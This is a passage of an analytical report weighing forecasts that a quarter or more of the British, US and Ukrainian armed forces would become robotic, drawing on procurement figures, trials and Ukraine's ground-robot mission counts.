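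Adding Carter's 30,000 robots to today's army would make it 22% robotic. It would need about 36,000 to reach 25% without cutting personnel. Britain may already have more than a quarter of that number in aerial drones alone.

Robots have replaced few posts, if any. The army shrank after 2020 for other reasons and has now started to grow again. In the year to March 2026, 980 more people joined than left. The government wants 76,000 regulars sometime between 2030 and 2035, compared with 40,000 in Carter's breakdown. The reviewers saw no scope to cut the number of trained regulars and wanted to increase the number of active reservists by a fifth when money allowed.

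Automation is replacing some office work. The ministry aims to automate at least 20% of its personnel, finance and commercial functions by July 2028. It is also moving regulars from administrative jobs to the front line, so the size of the army need not change.

Before the British evidence is considered, one in four is a fair starting estimate of the chance that a forecast of this kind will come true. The chance that the army will have 30,000 reusable robots of all sorts by the end of 2039 now looks better than even, because aerial drones are cheap and deliveries have risen fast. The chance that it will have 30,000 UGVs by then is perhaps one in ten. Carter's full forecast, with 30,000 robots and half as many regulars, would also require the government to reverse its policy.

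The orders that the army places by 2030 will show whether the UGV version is still possible. If a UGV lasts ten years in peacetime, the army would need to receive 3,000 a year throughout the 2030s to have 30,000 by the end of the decade. If it lasts five years, the army would need 6,000 a year from 2035. ARX Robotics, the company behind the Kenya trial, has committed to building 1,800 robotic vehicles a year, according to Forces News. If the British Army took every one, it would have 18,000 in service if they lasted ten years and 9,000 if they lasted five.

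A forecast of 30,000 UGVs would still be credible if, by the end of 2030, the army had several thousand in service or on firm order and contracts for at least 3,000 a year after that, probably from more than one factory. At an illustrative £50,000 each, 3,000 UGVs would cost £150 million a year, as much as the government now plans to spend in four years. Spending at that rate would take about 2% of the £36 billion provisionally planned for land equipment between 2030 and 2035, so the army could afford it if it made UGVs a priority. If the army has ordered only a few hundred by the end of 2030, reaching 30,000 in the 2030s would require buying on a wartime scale, as in Ukraine, whose defence ministry planned to contract 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026.

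## How is the American prediction faring?

Milley guessed that between 2034 and 2039, 25% to a third of the US military would be robotic. At the end of 2026, the US Army is ordering aerial drones in large numbers, but it has cancelled its main ground combat robot and is testing other ground robots in small batches. The forecast could still come true for the military as a whole if small drones count as robots. If only ground robots count, the army is far below a quarter, and it has requested more soldiers in its latest budget.

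### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

After Future Combat Systems collapsed, the Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) became the army's main attempt at an uncrewed vehicle that could fight beside tanks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) describes a January 2019 plan to build the RCV in three sizes. The light version would weigh up to 10 tons, and the army was prepared to lose it in combat. The medium version, at 10 to 20 tons, would be more durable, and the heavy version, at 20 to 30 tons, would be able to destroy any known enemy armoured vehicle. The robots would scout ahead of crewed vehicles and guard their flanks, while operators steered them from vehicles nearby. The army hoped that one operator would eventually control several robots.

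In January 2020 the army chose QinetiQ to build four light prototypes and Textron to build four medium ones. In August 2023 it put off the medium version, and its acquisition chief called the light one "a necessary first step before going to larger platforms". By March 2024 it had merged the remaining plans into a single vehicle, for which four companies were competing. The U.S. Army's *Army selects four companies for Robotic Combat Vehicle prototypes* gives the schedule: one winner in fiscal year 2025, up to nine full prototypes in 2026, a production decision in 2027 and the first equipped unit in 2028. (American fiscal years start the previous October.)

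The software was less advanced than the vehicles. After a test in June 2024, an official said that "industry is nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy". Lacdan (2024) reports in *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* that a cavalry troop tried that July to run four robots from two control vehicles and found that it needed a third. More than half of the platoon's vehicles were robots, but operating those four robots took three crewed vehicles.

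Textron won the Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) competition in early March 2025, but the army never signed the contract. Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition* reports that leaders had put the RCV on a list of cuts at about the same time, under an order to move 8% of the budget to higher priorities. In May the general in charge of ground combat vehicles told staff that development would stop. An army source said the service still needed such vehicles but didn't want to "downselect just to one vendor and pay almost $3 million per copy". *Senate authorizers still want the Army to buy six RCVs next year* (Minadeo, 2025) reported in July that a Senate committee had tried to save some of the work by adding $19 million for six more RCVs.

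In August 2025 the army asked companies about a cheaper machine, the Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle. The Defense Post's *US Army Seeks Ground Drone Prototype for Brigade-Level Support* gives a price cap of $650,000, less than a quarter of what the RCV would have cost. The vehicle must carry about a tonne, keep up with soldiers on foot and drive between points by itself, which sounds more like a load carrier than a small tank.

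The army also gave up its in-house self-driving software, which senators and companies had criticised, according to Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts* (2025). By July 2026 its leaders were giving priority to robots for breaching obstacles, carrying supplies and firing artillery or missiles, but not for scouting and escorting tanks, the RCV's original jobs. Between the January 2019 plan and the halt in May 2025, the programme produced prototypes but no vehicle for regular service.

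### "No blood for first contact"

The army wants robots for a different reason from the one press reports gave for Milley's forecast. The guiding rule for its human-machine teams, which it calls human-machine integrated formations, is "no blood for first contact", meaning that a robot should be in front when a unit runs into the enemy. *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) gives the other principle as "machines will not replace humans", so the army would still need the soldiers whose jobs the robots make safer.

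Young and Winstead describe the army's first platoon of this kind, which an experimental company at Fort Moore, Georgia, began setting up in September 2023. It had 18 infantry soldiers, and its layout implies three small ground vehicles (usually armed with machine guns), two robot dogs and about four reusable aerial drones. With about nine robots and 18 people, the platoon is roughly a third robotic by count, the top of Milley's range. But the robots did not replace any soldiers. The proposal is for a specialist platoon within an infantry battalion, and all 18 soldiers operate or direct the machines.

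The soldiers learned to use all the equipment in a week. In exercises, the drones destroyed whole platoons and armoured vehicles before any soldier fired a shot. The ground robots drew fire away from people, but their range was short unless a drone relayed the radio signal. They also needed more power and had to be tougher. Soldiers sometimes undermined the rule by opening fire before the robots had made contact.

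Other experiments also needed many people. Lacdan quotes an army colonel as saying that in some cases there were two soldiers to each robot, though the aim was one soldier for many robots. C4ISRNET's *Robots in the ranks* reports an early sketch by General James Rainey, then head of Army Futures Command, in which a company of 14 tanks gains four robots and ten soldiers.

In March 2025 the army planned one version of these formations for armoured units and another for infantry, according to The Washington Times (2025). By December the whole project was in doubt, although the army had awarded a contract for the formations' command software only that autumn. Alex Miller, the army's chief technology officer, told Breaking Defense that the acquisition chief would decide in 2026 which parts were still useful. Miller still supported the principle of putting machines ahead of soldiers in February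 2026, when he told The Washington Times (2026) that the first thing an enemy sees should be "not American soldiers, it's American technology".

### Experiments and prototypes in 2026

The same article reported that the 82nd Airborne Division, the 25th and 4th Infantry Divisions and the 36th Engineer Brigade were testing new technology. The best-documented trial took place in April, when the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used robots to break through a defended obstacle at Fort Polk in Louisiana. According to Breaking Defense's *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots* (2026), drones first attacked simulated jammers. Five waves of five drones each then struck bunkers and vehicles or dropped smoke, and two UGVs brought up explosive charges to clear mines and wire before the infantry went in.

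The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, judged the trial a success. The soldiers used dozens of drones and only two UGVs, so nearly all the robots were aircraft. Each drone had its own operator, and when one soldier tried to fly three in a separate exercise, it "didn't work that well". Bell has since reported better results with three to five per operator, and wants 15 to 30. He also said the ground robots needed to be more robust so they wouldn't get stuck.

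Alongside the experiments, the army started several competitions for UGVs:

| Effort | Job | Companies | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanned Systems (UxS) | Self-driving squad vehicles, later widened to any vehicle | Forterra, Overland AI, Scout AI | Demonstrations planned for May 2026 |
| Project Sustainment | Medium-sized supply robots | Five | Prototypes |
| Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability | Clearing minefields and obstacles | Caterpillar, Forterra, IDV USA, Overland AI | Trial with a unit in early 2027 |
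| Infantry Last Tactical Mile | Resupply and casualty evacuation | Six | Trial with a unit in early 2027 |
| Autonomous Transport Vehicle System | Heavy supply trucks | Forterra, Carnegie Robotics | First deliveries to units planned for fiscal 2027 |

Infantry Last Tactical Mile is the closest of these programs to what ground robots do in Ukraine. The "last tactical mile" is the dangerous stretch between support units and the front line. The army asked for proposals in April 2026 and on 11 August named the six companies it had chosen: Maren-Go, Overland AI, Forterra, Hendrick's Motorsports, American Rheinmetall and HDT. Each will supply four prototypes, for a total of 24, according to Breaking Defense's *Army awards 6 companies prototype contracts for last tactical mile program* (2026). The robots will carry supplies forward, bring wounded soldiers back and extend the radio network.

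An army unit will assess the vehicles in early 2027, after a series of demonstrations. The results will inform a decision about production, according to John's *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* (2026). The army has not promised to buy any particular number. On the breaching robots, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the army wanted the best solution "that we can afford" (*Army selects four companies for new autonomous breaching program*, 2026).

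### What the fiscal 2027 budget pays for

A programme of record is a US weapons programme with an approved requirement and its own budget line, as opposed to an experiment. The fiscal 2027 budget reportedly contains no such programme for UGVs, which is consistent with the new competitions, since all of them still depend on a later production decision. The U.S. Army's *Army unveils FY27 budget request focused on Soldiers and transformation* highlights a tiltrotor aircraft, a new Abrams tank, defences against small drones and the THAAD missile defence system, but no ground robot. It lists only highlights, however, and could omit smaller items. The contracting database HigherGov describes a separate robotics budget line as paying to mature technology for "potential transition into Army Programs of Record", which implies that the technology has not yet made that transition.

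The reports are exaggerated, though, if taken literally. Young and Winstead list the Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport, a robot that carries infantry's heavy loads, as a programme of record. *U.S. Army Cancels Robotic Combat Vehicle Program*, from the minor trade site Robotics Press, gives a maximum of 2,195 vehicles for the transport's next version, with production from fiscal 2027 if the army goes ahead. With roughly 450,000 soldiers on active duty, 2,195 vehicles would be about 0.5% of the force by count.

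Crewed vehicles still get far more money than robotic ones. The request includes nearly $547 million for 19 XM30s, the planned replacement for the Bradley infantry fighting vehicle, according to Breaking Defense. At the cap of $650,000 each, the same sum would buy about 840 of the RCV's cheaper successors.

The largest new sum for robots of any kind is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon organisation that covers air, sea and land. Its budget had been about $226 million. The Pentagon requested about $54 billion for it in fiscal 2027, out of roughly $74 billion for drones and defences against them, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts. On 29 April 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told a House committee that the department would soon announce a "sub-unified command of autonomous warfare". MeriTalk explains that such a command sits within a larger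 one and puts forces from several services under a single commander.

A headquarters of this kind could help by giving robots a senior advocate who doesn't also run tank or helicopter units. But its place in the hierarchy has been unclear. The Cipher Brief cites internal documents that outline a full combatant command, the highest level, and DefenseScoop describes a proposal for one with its own testing powers and limited authority to buy equipment.

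The money is uncertain too. The Cipher Brief places the $54.6 billion in the Pentagon's reconciliation request, so it depends on a special budget bill separate from normal annual funding. If Congress doesn't pass that bill, the group could receive only a small fraction of the money. In October 2026 Defense One reported that funding and force structure, meaning the units and people available, could hinder the new command. Even full funding would not guarantee many UGVs, because the group must also pay for aircraft and vessels.

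### Aerial drones and the missed Replicator target

The Pentagon has already missed one large target for drones. In 2023 it launched Replicator to deliver "multiple thousands" of expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered only hundreds, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace). Most were Switchblades, flying munitions that cost about $100,000 each, whereas most expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000.

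Steckler interviewed two officials who had worked on Replicator, and both blamed bureaucracy. The initiative had no budget line of its own and borrowed money from the services, so it had to use their existing contracts. A committee from the services chose the aircraft. Two offices then managed the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and the other for its warhead.

The new targets are far higher. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme aims for about 340,000 small drones by 2027, and the army wants a million by 2028. The table shows the robotic share that each target would produce, based on the 1.2 million active-duty personnel in Milley's May 2023 speech and assuming every drone were in stock at once.

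| What counts as a robot | Number | Count share of the US military |
|---|---|---|
| Drones in the 2027 target | 340,000 | 22% |
| Drones in the 2028 target | 1,000,000 | 45% |
| Reusable drones, if they were a tenth of that million | 100,000 | 8% |

On the most generous count, the US military could pass Milley's "third" before 2034 even if the targets slipped by several years. But many of the drones will be weapons that explode on impact. Bell, who builds such drones in his brigade's workshop for about $750 each, said he has to think of them "more like artillery shells".

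Bell's estimate of wartime demand shows how little this version of the forecast means. He thinks his brigade would need 1,000 drones a week, which he scaled up to 150,000 to 200,000 a month for the whole army. One month's supply would make an army of 450,000 soldiers 25% to 31% robotic, but the share would fall to almost nothing once the soldiers had used the drones.

### Eight bottlenecks

Steckler, a former army aviation officer at the research organisation GovAI, sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units and human oversight. The paper's case study is autonomous drones, and most of its examples are aircraft or vessels, but some of the obstacles are worse for ground robots.

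The clearest problems are technical. Ground robots have to deal with clutter, smoke and deliberate deception. Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, has data from more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate, and still uses remote staff to help them out of difficult situations. No army has comparable data for the terrain of its next war. Small machines also have little room for computers and batteries, and the best object-recognition software that fits on board performs about 30% worse than laboratory versions. A UGV can carry more than a small quadcopter, but better sensors and processors make it more expensive to lose.

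These problems limit the robots' autonomy more than their numbers. Steckler thinks the United States may end up with many cheap machines that people operate and far fewer large autonomous ones. That could fulfill Milley's forecast if every machine counts, but it would save few jobs because each cheap machine would still need someone's attention.

Integration affects both measures. Units need trained operators, radio frequencies that don't interfere with one another, spare batteries and a way to recover broken machines. Steckler points out that the burden grows with every different system a force adopts. The army's breaching, supply and last-mile efforts alone have 15 places for companies, so it could end up with a mixed fleet that is hard to repair. Griessel (2026) says in *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* that Ukraine already has this problem because its manufacturers do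 not build to common standards.

Manufacturing is a serious constraint on American aerial drones and perhaps a milder one on UGVs. American rules keep Chinese components out of weapons, and one manufacturer told Steckler that this made drones "literally 100 times more expensive" to build. American factory workers also earn about ten times as much as comparable workers in Ukraine. UGVs need motors, batteries and electronics too, but the United States already mass-produces off-road vehicles, and some companies in the last-mile competition are adapting them. Overland AI's entry is a modified Polaris buggy.

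Testing takes time for good reason. The navy ordered the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012, cleared it for operations only in 2019, and decided to retire it in 2024. Ukraine has cut the approval time for new uncrewed systems from a year or two to as little as two weeks, which it can do because the machines are cheap and soldiers stop using the ones that fail. The US Army could approve supply robots in much the same way, but it could hardly do so with a 20-ton armed vehicle driving among its own troops. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut its central testing staff by nearly 74%, which may speed up purchases but makes it more likely that soldiers will receive robots they can't rely on.

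Steckler complains that the military resists new methods and clings to bad choices once it has made them. The army spent about a decade pairing Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones, although units going to war left the drones behind. The RCV only partly fits this pattern, because leaders cancelled it before production. Miller argued that reform depends on stopping programmes "even if they're new". Cancelling the RCV was probably sensible at $3 million a vehicle, but every restart takes time, and the period in Milley's forecast begins in less than eight years.

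Politics and oversight matter less for most unmanned ground vehicles. Congress can delay funding or protect older equipment, but in this case a Senate committee wanted more ground robots than the army did. Rules about the use of force barely affect machines that carry water or stretchers.

Steckler thinks a total war against an equal opponent would loosen most of the eight constraints. But factories and new supply chains would still take time to build, so a country that waited for war to start might get its robots too late.

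### Reasons to expect faster change

Recent American experience offers some support for faster adoption. The small company SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, and the US military was using it in combat less than a year later. In the first round of Drone Dominance, a Ukrainian producer working with a British partner beat American companies by more than ten points out of 100. Neither example involves a ground vehicle, but they show that the Pentagon can buy simple machines quickly, and from foreign designers, when it chooses to.

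Griessel reports that Ukraine may receive 50,000 ground robots in 2026, so American officers no longer have to guess whether UGVs are useful in war. The US military is starting to respond, though many American models are more complicated than the expendable ones Kyiv buys (Croxton, 2026, *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*). That could change if the 2027 trials favour the simpler vehicles. Self-driving trucks may arrive even sooner. *Army Aims To Begin Fielding First Autonomous Logistics Trucks In FY '27* (Defense Daily) reports that the army hopes to start issuing them this fiscal year, budgets permitting.

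Planning for Europe is moving the same way. In May 2026 a senator told a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) that the army's concept for deterring Russia on NATO's eastern flank begins with a "largely unmanned tripwire". Sensors and aerial drones could make up much of this tripwire, but the army might also want thousands of UGVs for it within a few years.

Price matters more than any of this. For UGVs to make up a quarter of the force by count, an army of 450,000 soldiers would need 150,000 of them. If each lasted ten years in peacetime, the army would have to receive 15,000 a year throughout the 2030s. At $650,000 each, that would cost $9.75 billion a year. At $30,000 each, the upper end of the Ukrainian range, it would cost $450 million a year, which is less than the army wants to spend on 19 XM30s.

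### The verdict by count and by posts

The result by count depends almost entirely on small drones. If single-use drones in storage count as robots, the US military will very probably reach 25% by 2039 and could do so before 2030. If only reusable machines count, it needs about 400,000 of them. The chance of that is perhaps one in three, which is slightly above the starting estimate of one in four for forecasts of this kind because funding has grown and the drones are cheap. The chance is higher for Carter's 30,000 reusable robots, since the British Army already has 10,000 small drones and the American targets rely heavily on expendable ones. The chance that UGVs alone will make up a quarter of the US Army by 2039 is about one in twenty.

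Measured by the number of soldiers' posts replaced by robots, the forecast has made no progress. Milley expected the number of soldiers to fall, but the fiscal 2027 budget request would increase it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the request as a deliberate effort to expand the army's personnel alongside its equipment, partly to provide trained people to operate and maintain the new systems. The army has not attributed any planned cut in soldiers to robots, and for now it expects robots to create work for more soldiers.

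## How robotic have ground forces become in Ukraine?

Ukraine is the largest test so far of how quickly an army at war can add ground robots. Its UGVs completed 31,398 supply and evacuation missions in October 2026, more than four times as many as in January. UGVs make as many as 90% of deliveries in the units that rely on them most. Yet they probably account for less than 1% of Ukraine's forces by count, because the army has hundreds of thousands of soldiers and most of the robots seem to last only a few months.

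### Missions, orders and deliveries

Nearly all the public figures come from Ukraine's defence ministry, which takes its mission counts from Delta, the software that units use to plan operations and report results. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) reports that monthly missions rose from 7,511 in January to 25,143 in August, and that the year's total had reached about 112,000 by early September. 24 Канал's *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК* (2026) gives the ministry's count for September as 28,491. Farrell's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) puts October's count above 30,000. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* reports 31,769 missions in November and 203,019 over the eleven months.

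These are counts of trips, so a robot that makes ten runs adds ten to the total. They include only supply and evacuation, not attacks. Farrell writes that units log each successful mission, so runs in which the robot hit a mine may be missing. Units have a reason to report every mission they can, because each confirmed one earns them "ePoints" to spend on drones, jammers or more robots in Brave1 Market, an official online shop. Specialists from Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, check the results, which should limit overreporting.

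Much of the growth came from new users. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026), a study for the online magazine War on the Rocks, reports that the number of units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May. Missions per unit hardly changed, going from 64 to 61. By November almost every brigade had a UGV company or battalion, so Ukraine can't keep adding new users for much longer. This may help to explain why growth has slowed. Missions rose by 26% in August, 13% in September, 10% in October and only 1% in November. However, November is muddy and a day shorter than October, and a single month doesn't establish a plateau.

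Figures for the machines themselves are harder to interpret, because some count orders, some deliveries and some only intentions.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, 18 April 2026 | Orders planned for the first half of 2026 |
| 25,000 | President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, 27 April | Orders "already contracted" |
| At least 50,000 | Zelenskyy, 27 April | Target for supply to the forces in 2026 |
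| More than 22,000 | Defence ministry, July and August | Signed orders for 2026 |
| "Thousands" | Defence ministry, July | Robots delivered to combat units |
| 2,069 | Defence ministry, July | Deliveries that units chose for themselves on a state platform |

Zelenskyy's figure of 25,000, reported in Interfax-Ukraine's *Zelenskyy orders General Staff, Defense Ministry to review actual need* (2026), conflicts with the ministry's later, lower figure. He was probably repeating the plan that Fedorov had announced nine days earlier, as reported by UNITED24 Media. The ministry was still about 12% short of that plan in July, after the deadline had passed. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) still gave the figure as "more than 22,000" in late August. That was nearly double the total for 2025, which implies 11,000 to 12,000 orders that year.

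Zelenskyy set the target of 50,000 in an evening address quoted in *Zelenskyy orders supply of 50,000 ground robotic systems to military in 2026* (Kizilov, 2026). Ihor Shmyryov, who heads Brave1's UGV department, told the Milwaukee Independent that he expected Ukraine to exceed it once direct purchases by brigades were included. By July, units had also ordered almost 1.9 billion hryvnias' worth of UGVs through Brave1 Market. At about 44 hryvnias to the dollar and $10,000 to $30,000 per UGV, that is roughly 1,400 to 4,300 UGVs. Other buyers and orders later in the year would have to account for well over 20,000 more. Ukraine may have ordered 50,000 by the end of the year, but it seems unlikely that all of them will have reached the troops.

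Delo.ua's *Закупівлі зросли майже вдвічі* (2026), the source for the July deliveries, says that most of the robots are supply models, with smaller numbers for engineering and combat. The ministry has not said how many are in working order at any one time, but we can estimate this from the mission count. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, describes a unit that used one Termit robot for 18 sorties in a month. At that rate, October's missions would have required about 1,700 robots, or about 7,000 if the average robot went out once a week. The working fleet therefore probably numbers in the thousands, well below the number on order.

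### What the robots do

Lesia Bidochko, a political scientist at the European Policy Institute in Kyiv, explains why UGVs are mainly used for supply. Large trucks can still bring ammunition, food and water to distribution points in the rear. Troops then move the loads onto pickups, then onto motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and then onto their own backs. Each transfer reduces the load and creates a pattern that Russian reconnaissance can spot. Small piloted drones now watch the last stretch so closely that ordinary vehicles can hardly use it. UGVs take over at the last point an ordinary vehicle can reach with tolerable risk, usually carrying 200 to 300 kg, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026).

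In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own ground-robot battalion, about 95% of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2% are combat. Bidochko gives this breakdown for that brigade only, but the Khartia formation reports a similar pattern. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons in January 2026. At 200 to 300 kg a trip, 300 tons is 1,000 to 1,500 full loads, equal to 13% to 20% of all the missions Delta recorded that month, so a few enthusiastic units were evidently carrying out a large share of them.

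The brigade also says that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations of wounded and dead soldiers. These trips can be very slow. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a Bizon robot took 12 hours to fetch a casualty from about 12 km away and bring him back, an average of 2 km an hour. A drone hit the robot on the way and it briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived. In another case, a wounded man was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. His side lost six robots trying to rescue him. A seventh was damaged but brought him out after a 64 km journey.

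Bidochko argues that the fleet mainly replaces labour and adds little firepower. How much labour it saves is less clear. Ten soldiers would have to carry 25 kg each to move a 250 kg load. The Termit in the Lowy Institute's example averaged about five hours a sortie and, if it was typical, one operator controlled it for most of that time. That is a large saving on carrying, but other people have to plan the route, load the robot, watch for drones and repair it. The clearer gain is that fewer people enter the most dangerous area.

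### Shared software and a mixed fleet

In June 2024 Ukraine set up the Unmanned Systems Forces, a single command for air, sea and ground systems. That November the government paid for its first ground robots and opened the first school for their operators. By the middle of 2026 the ministry had certified seven private schools, and more than 200 companies were making ground robots.

Delta lets commanders plan and track ground robots alongside aerial and naval drones. The points system rewards units for completed missions and lets the ministry see which equipment they buy. Bidochko argues that these shared systems matter more than any vehicle, and calls robots without them "isolated tools". This is plausible, but the study doesn't compare similar units with and without Delta, so it can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of having more robots.

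The study also credits common standards with turning the output of 200 manufacturers into something close to a single fleet. Griessel, however, complains that Ukrainian manufacturers don't build to common standards. *For first time, Ukraine is tendering ground robots to ministry-set specifications* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the ministry approved 67 new Ukrainian models in the first part of 2026 and announced its first tender based on its own specifications only in August. Ukraine seems to have standardised its data before its vehicles. Under the tender, no company can win more than half of any class, which protects against the failure of one supplier but will keep the fleet mixed.

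### Armed robots and the people behind them

Khartia carried out Ukraine's first documented all-robot assault in December 2024. In July 2025, the 3rd Assault Brigade said Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots, with no Ukrainian casualties. Such operations keep infantry out of the attack but still require many people.

In February 2026, one of Khartia's special operations companies attacked a position in Kupiansk with ground robots and exploding drones. The company says it killed the ten Russians holding the position. No Ukrainian soldier took part on the battlefield, but Militarnyi's *Lava Regiment Carried Out Fully Robotized Operation to Eliminate Russian Forces* reports that dozens of planners, scouts, operators, engineers, mechanics and signallers worked on the operation.

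In April 2026 the president's office announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry or losses, according to UNITED24 Media. Holding a position is harder, but the Lowy Institute mentions a ground robot with a machine gun that reportedly held one for about 45 days. Someone must have watched through its cameras for much of that time, and people or other robots must have brought it ammunition and power.

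The landing on the Kinburn Spit, a strip of Russian-held land on the Black Sea, is a clearer example of how a robot can replace soldiers. Ukrainian commandos raided the spit in August 2024. In July 2026 the 123rd Brigade sent an uncrewed boat, which put ashore a robot that engaged targets with a machine gun. People operated the gun remotely, and AI software helped them aim.

The largest reported attack took place near Lyman in the autumn of 2026. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* cites Russian accounts of 28 robots from Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps. Two carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried pairs of anti-tank weapons and eight were meant to explode at their targets. The Russian sources say their forces repelled the attack. Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026) also concludes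 that Russian drones won, but expects later attempts to do better because Ukraine is building so many robots. The assault would have required about 28 operators, plus support staff, under Bidochko's rule that each additional machine generally needs another operator.

These cases show that armed robots can attack and sometimes hold a position, but not how often the robots succeed. Armies publicise their victories, and the Lyman assault became known through the side that claimed to have stopped it. If the 3rd Assault Brigade's 2% applied across Ukraine, robots would have carried out about 660 combat missions in October. The true number could be much lower, since few units have as much experience with robots.

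### The robotic share

Zelenskyy said in January 2025 that Ukraine's army had 880,000 people. The table uses that figure to calculate the count share. If the army were 100,000 larger or smaller, the first result would still be between 2.2% and 2.7%.

| Assumption | UGVs in service | Count share |
|---|---|---|
| All 22,000 ordered robots arrive and survive | 22,000 | 2.4% |
| All 50,000 in Zelenskyy's target arrive and survive | 50,000 | 5.4% |
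| 22,000 arrive over a year and last three months each | 5,500 | 0.6% |
| 22,000 arrive over a year and last one month each | 1,833 | 0.2% |
| 50,000 arrive over a year and last three months each | 12,500 | 1.4% |

The three-month lifetime comes from the Khartia commander's statement that robots used to last 12 to 15 missions, at about one mission a week. This fits the other evidence fairly well, since a fleet of 5,500 would have had to average just under six trips per robot in October, or a little more than one a week.

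The same commander's figure for the Kupiansk area, three or four missions per robot, can't be typical of the whole front. At that rate, units would have lost more than 50,000 robots in the 203,019 missions from January to November. The ministry ordered about 34,000 in 2025 and 2026 combined, and some of those hadn't arrived. Even if Ukraine had received and lost all 34,000, they would have averaged six missions each. The average must be higher, unless units obtained many robots elsewhere.

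Robot losses are still heavy. Maksym Vasylchenko, the head of the robot maker Tencore, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day, or about 700 to 1,800 a year. That brigade must be exceptional, because if 230 units each lost two a day, they would need about 168,000 replacements a year. CEPA, a research organisation in Washington, describes the supply roads to the city of Kostiantynivka as littered with wrecked robots.

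For UGVs to make up a quarter of a force that includes 880,000 people, Ukraine would need about 293,000 in service. If each lasted three months, Ukraine would need 1.17 million new ones a year, more than 50 times the orders announced by August. The share is much higher if aerial drones are counted. *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War* (Bidochko, 2026) gives projected production of five million small piloted drones in 2026. One month's output would make up 32% of the force if all of it were in stock at once. Ukraine could therefore already be at the top of Milley's range or still below 1%, depending on whether single-use drones count.

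A third measure is the share of tasks that robots do. In the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, ground robots handle up to 90% of deliveries, and a colonel in another brigade put their share of front-line logistics at 70%. Small Wars Journal's national figure of roughly 80% is harder to check without a count of all deliveries, and heavy aerial drones already bring almost everything to some of the most forward positions. But even if the true national share were half as large, ground robots would be doing a large part of one of the force's most dangerous jobs while making up less than 1% of the force.

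### What Ukrainian commanders expected

Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, has made the boldest forecast. According to the Lowy Institute, he argued that units making active use of UGVs could need up to 30% fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80% fewer. The 30% forecast is due now, but the ministry's mission counts can't be used to check it because they don't show how many infantry a unit needs.

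Unit strength wouldn't show whether Biletskyi was right either, because Ukraine's shortage of soldiers also leaves infantry posts empty. The best evidence for him is indirect. Soldiers on foot used to carry many of the loads that robots now bring, and some of those soldiers can presumably do other work. But only 2% of robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade are combat, so robots have barely begun to take over the rest of an infantryman's job. Captain Yabchanka said his battalion had reduced risk but not personnel, which also suggests that 30% was too optimistic for most units.

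In 2024 Ukraine's General Staff used a model to estimate that systematic use of ground robots could cut personnel losses in the units they support by up to 30%. This is a different 30% from Biletskyi's. Fewer deaths and injuries would leave an army with more soldiers, so the General Staff's forecast could come true without any reduction in posts. The Modern War Institute, at the US military academy at West Point, likewise writes that Ukraine's emerging concept for ground robots does not aim to replace soldiers.

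Fedorov's forecast concerned tasks, with the goal that robots would eventually carry out all front-line logistics. He gave no date. Some units are close to that goal, but the last few deliveries will probably be the hardest to automate because they go to places that wheeled or tracked robots can't reach.

### Russia's ground robots

Russia also has a substantial programme, though much less is known about it. Bidochko counts at least 32 documented Russian models, of which at least 20 have been used in combat. The best known are the Depesha and the Kurier (Courier). The study finds nothing close to Ukraine's number of missions, but Russia doesn't publish an equivalent of the Delta figures, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

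Ukrainian claims about Russian losses give a rough idea of scale. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) notes that the General Staff's tally since 2022 was only 3,213. The two numbers don't necessarily contradict each other, because a robot that is hit isn't always destroyed and several units may report the same one. Either would mean that Russia has sent thousands of ground robots to the front. Ukraine also says the losses are forcing Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs, which would suggest that Russia had come to depend on robots for some of those runs.

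Russian forces have also used armed robots. Axe relays a Russian government account of an attack in which one robot blew up at a Ukrainian position, a Courier robot fired a grenade launcher at the remaining soldiers, and a second Courier laid mines to block a counterattack.

### Does wartime Ukraine stand for other armies?

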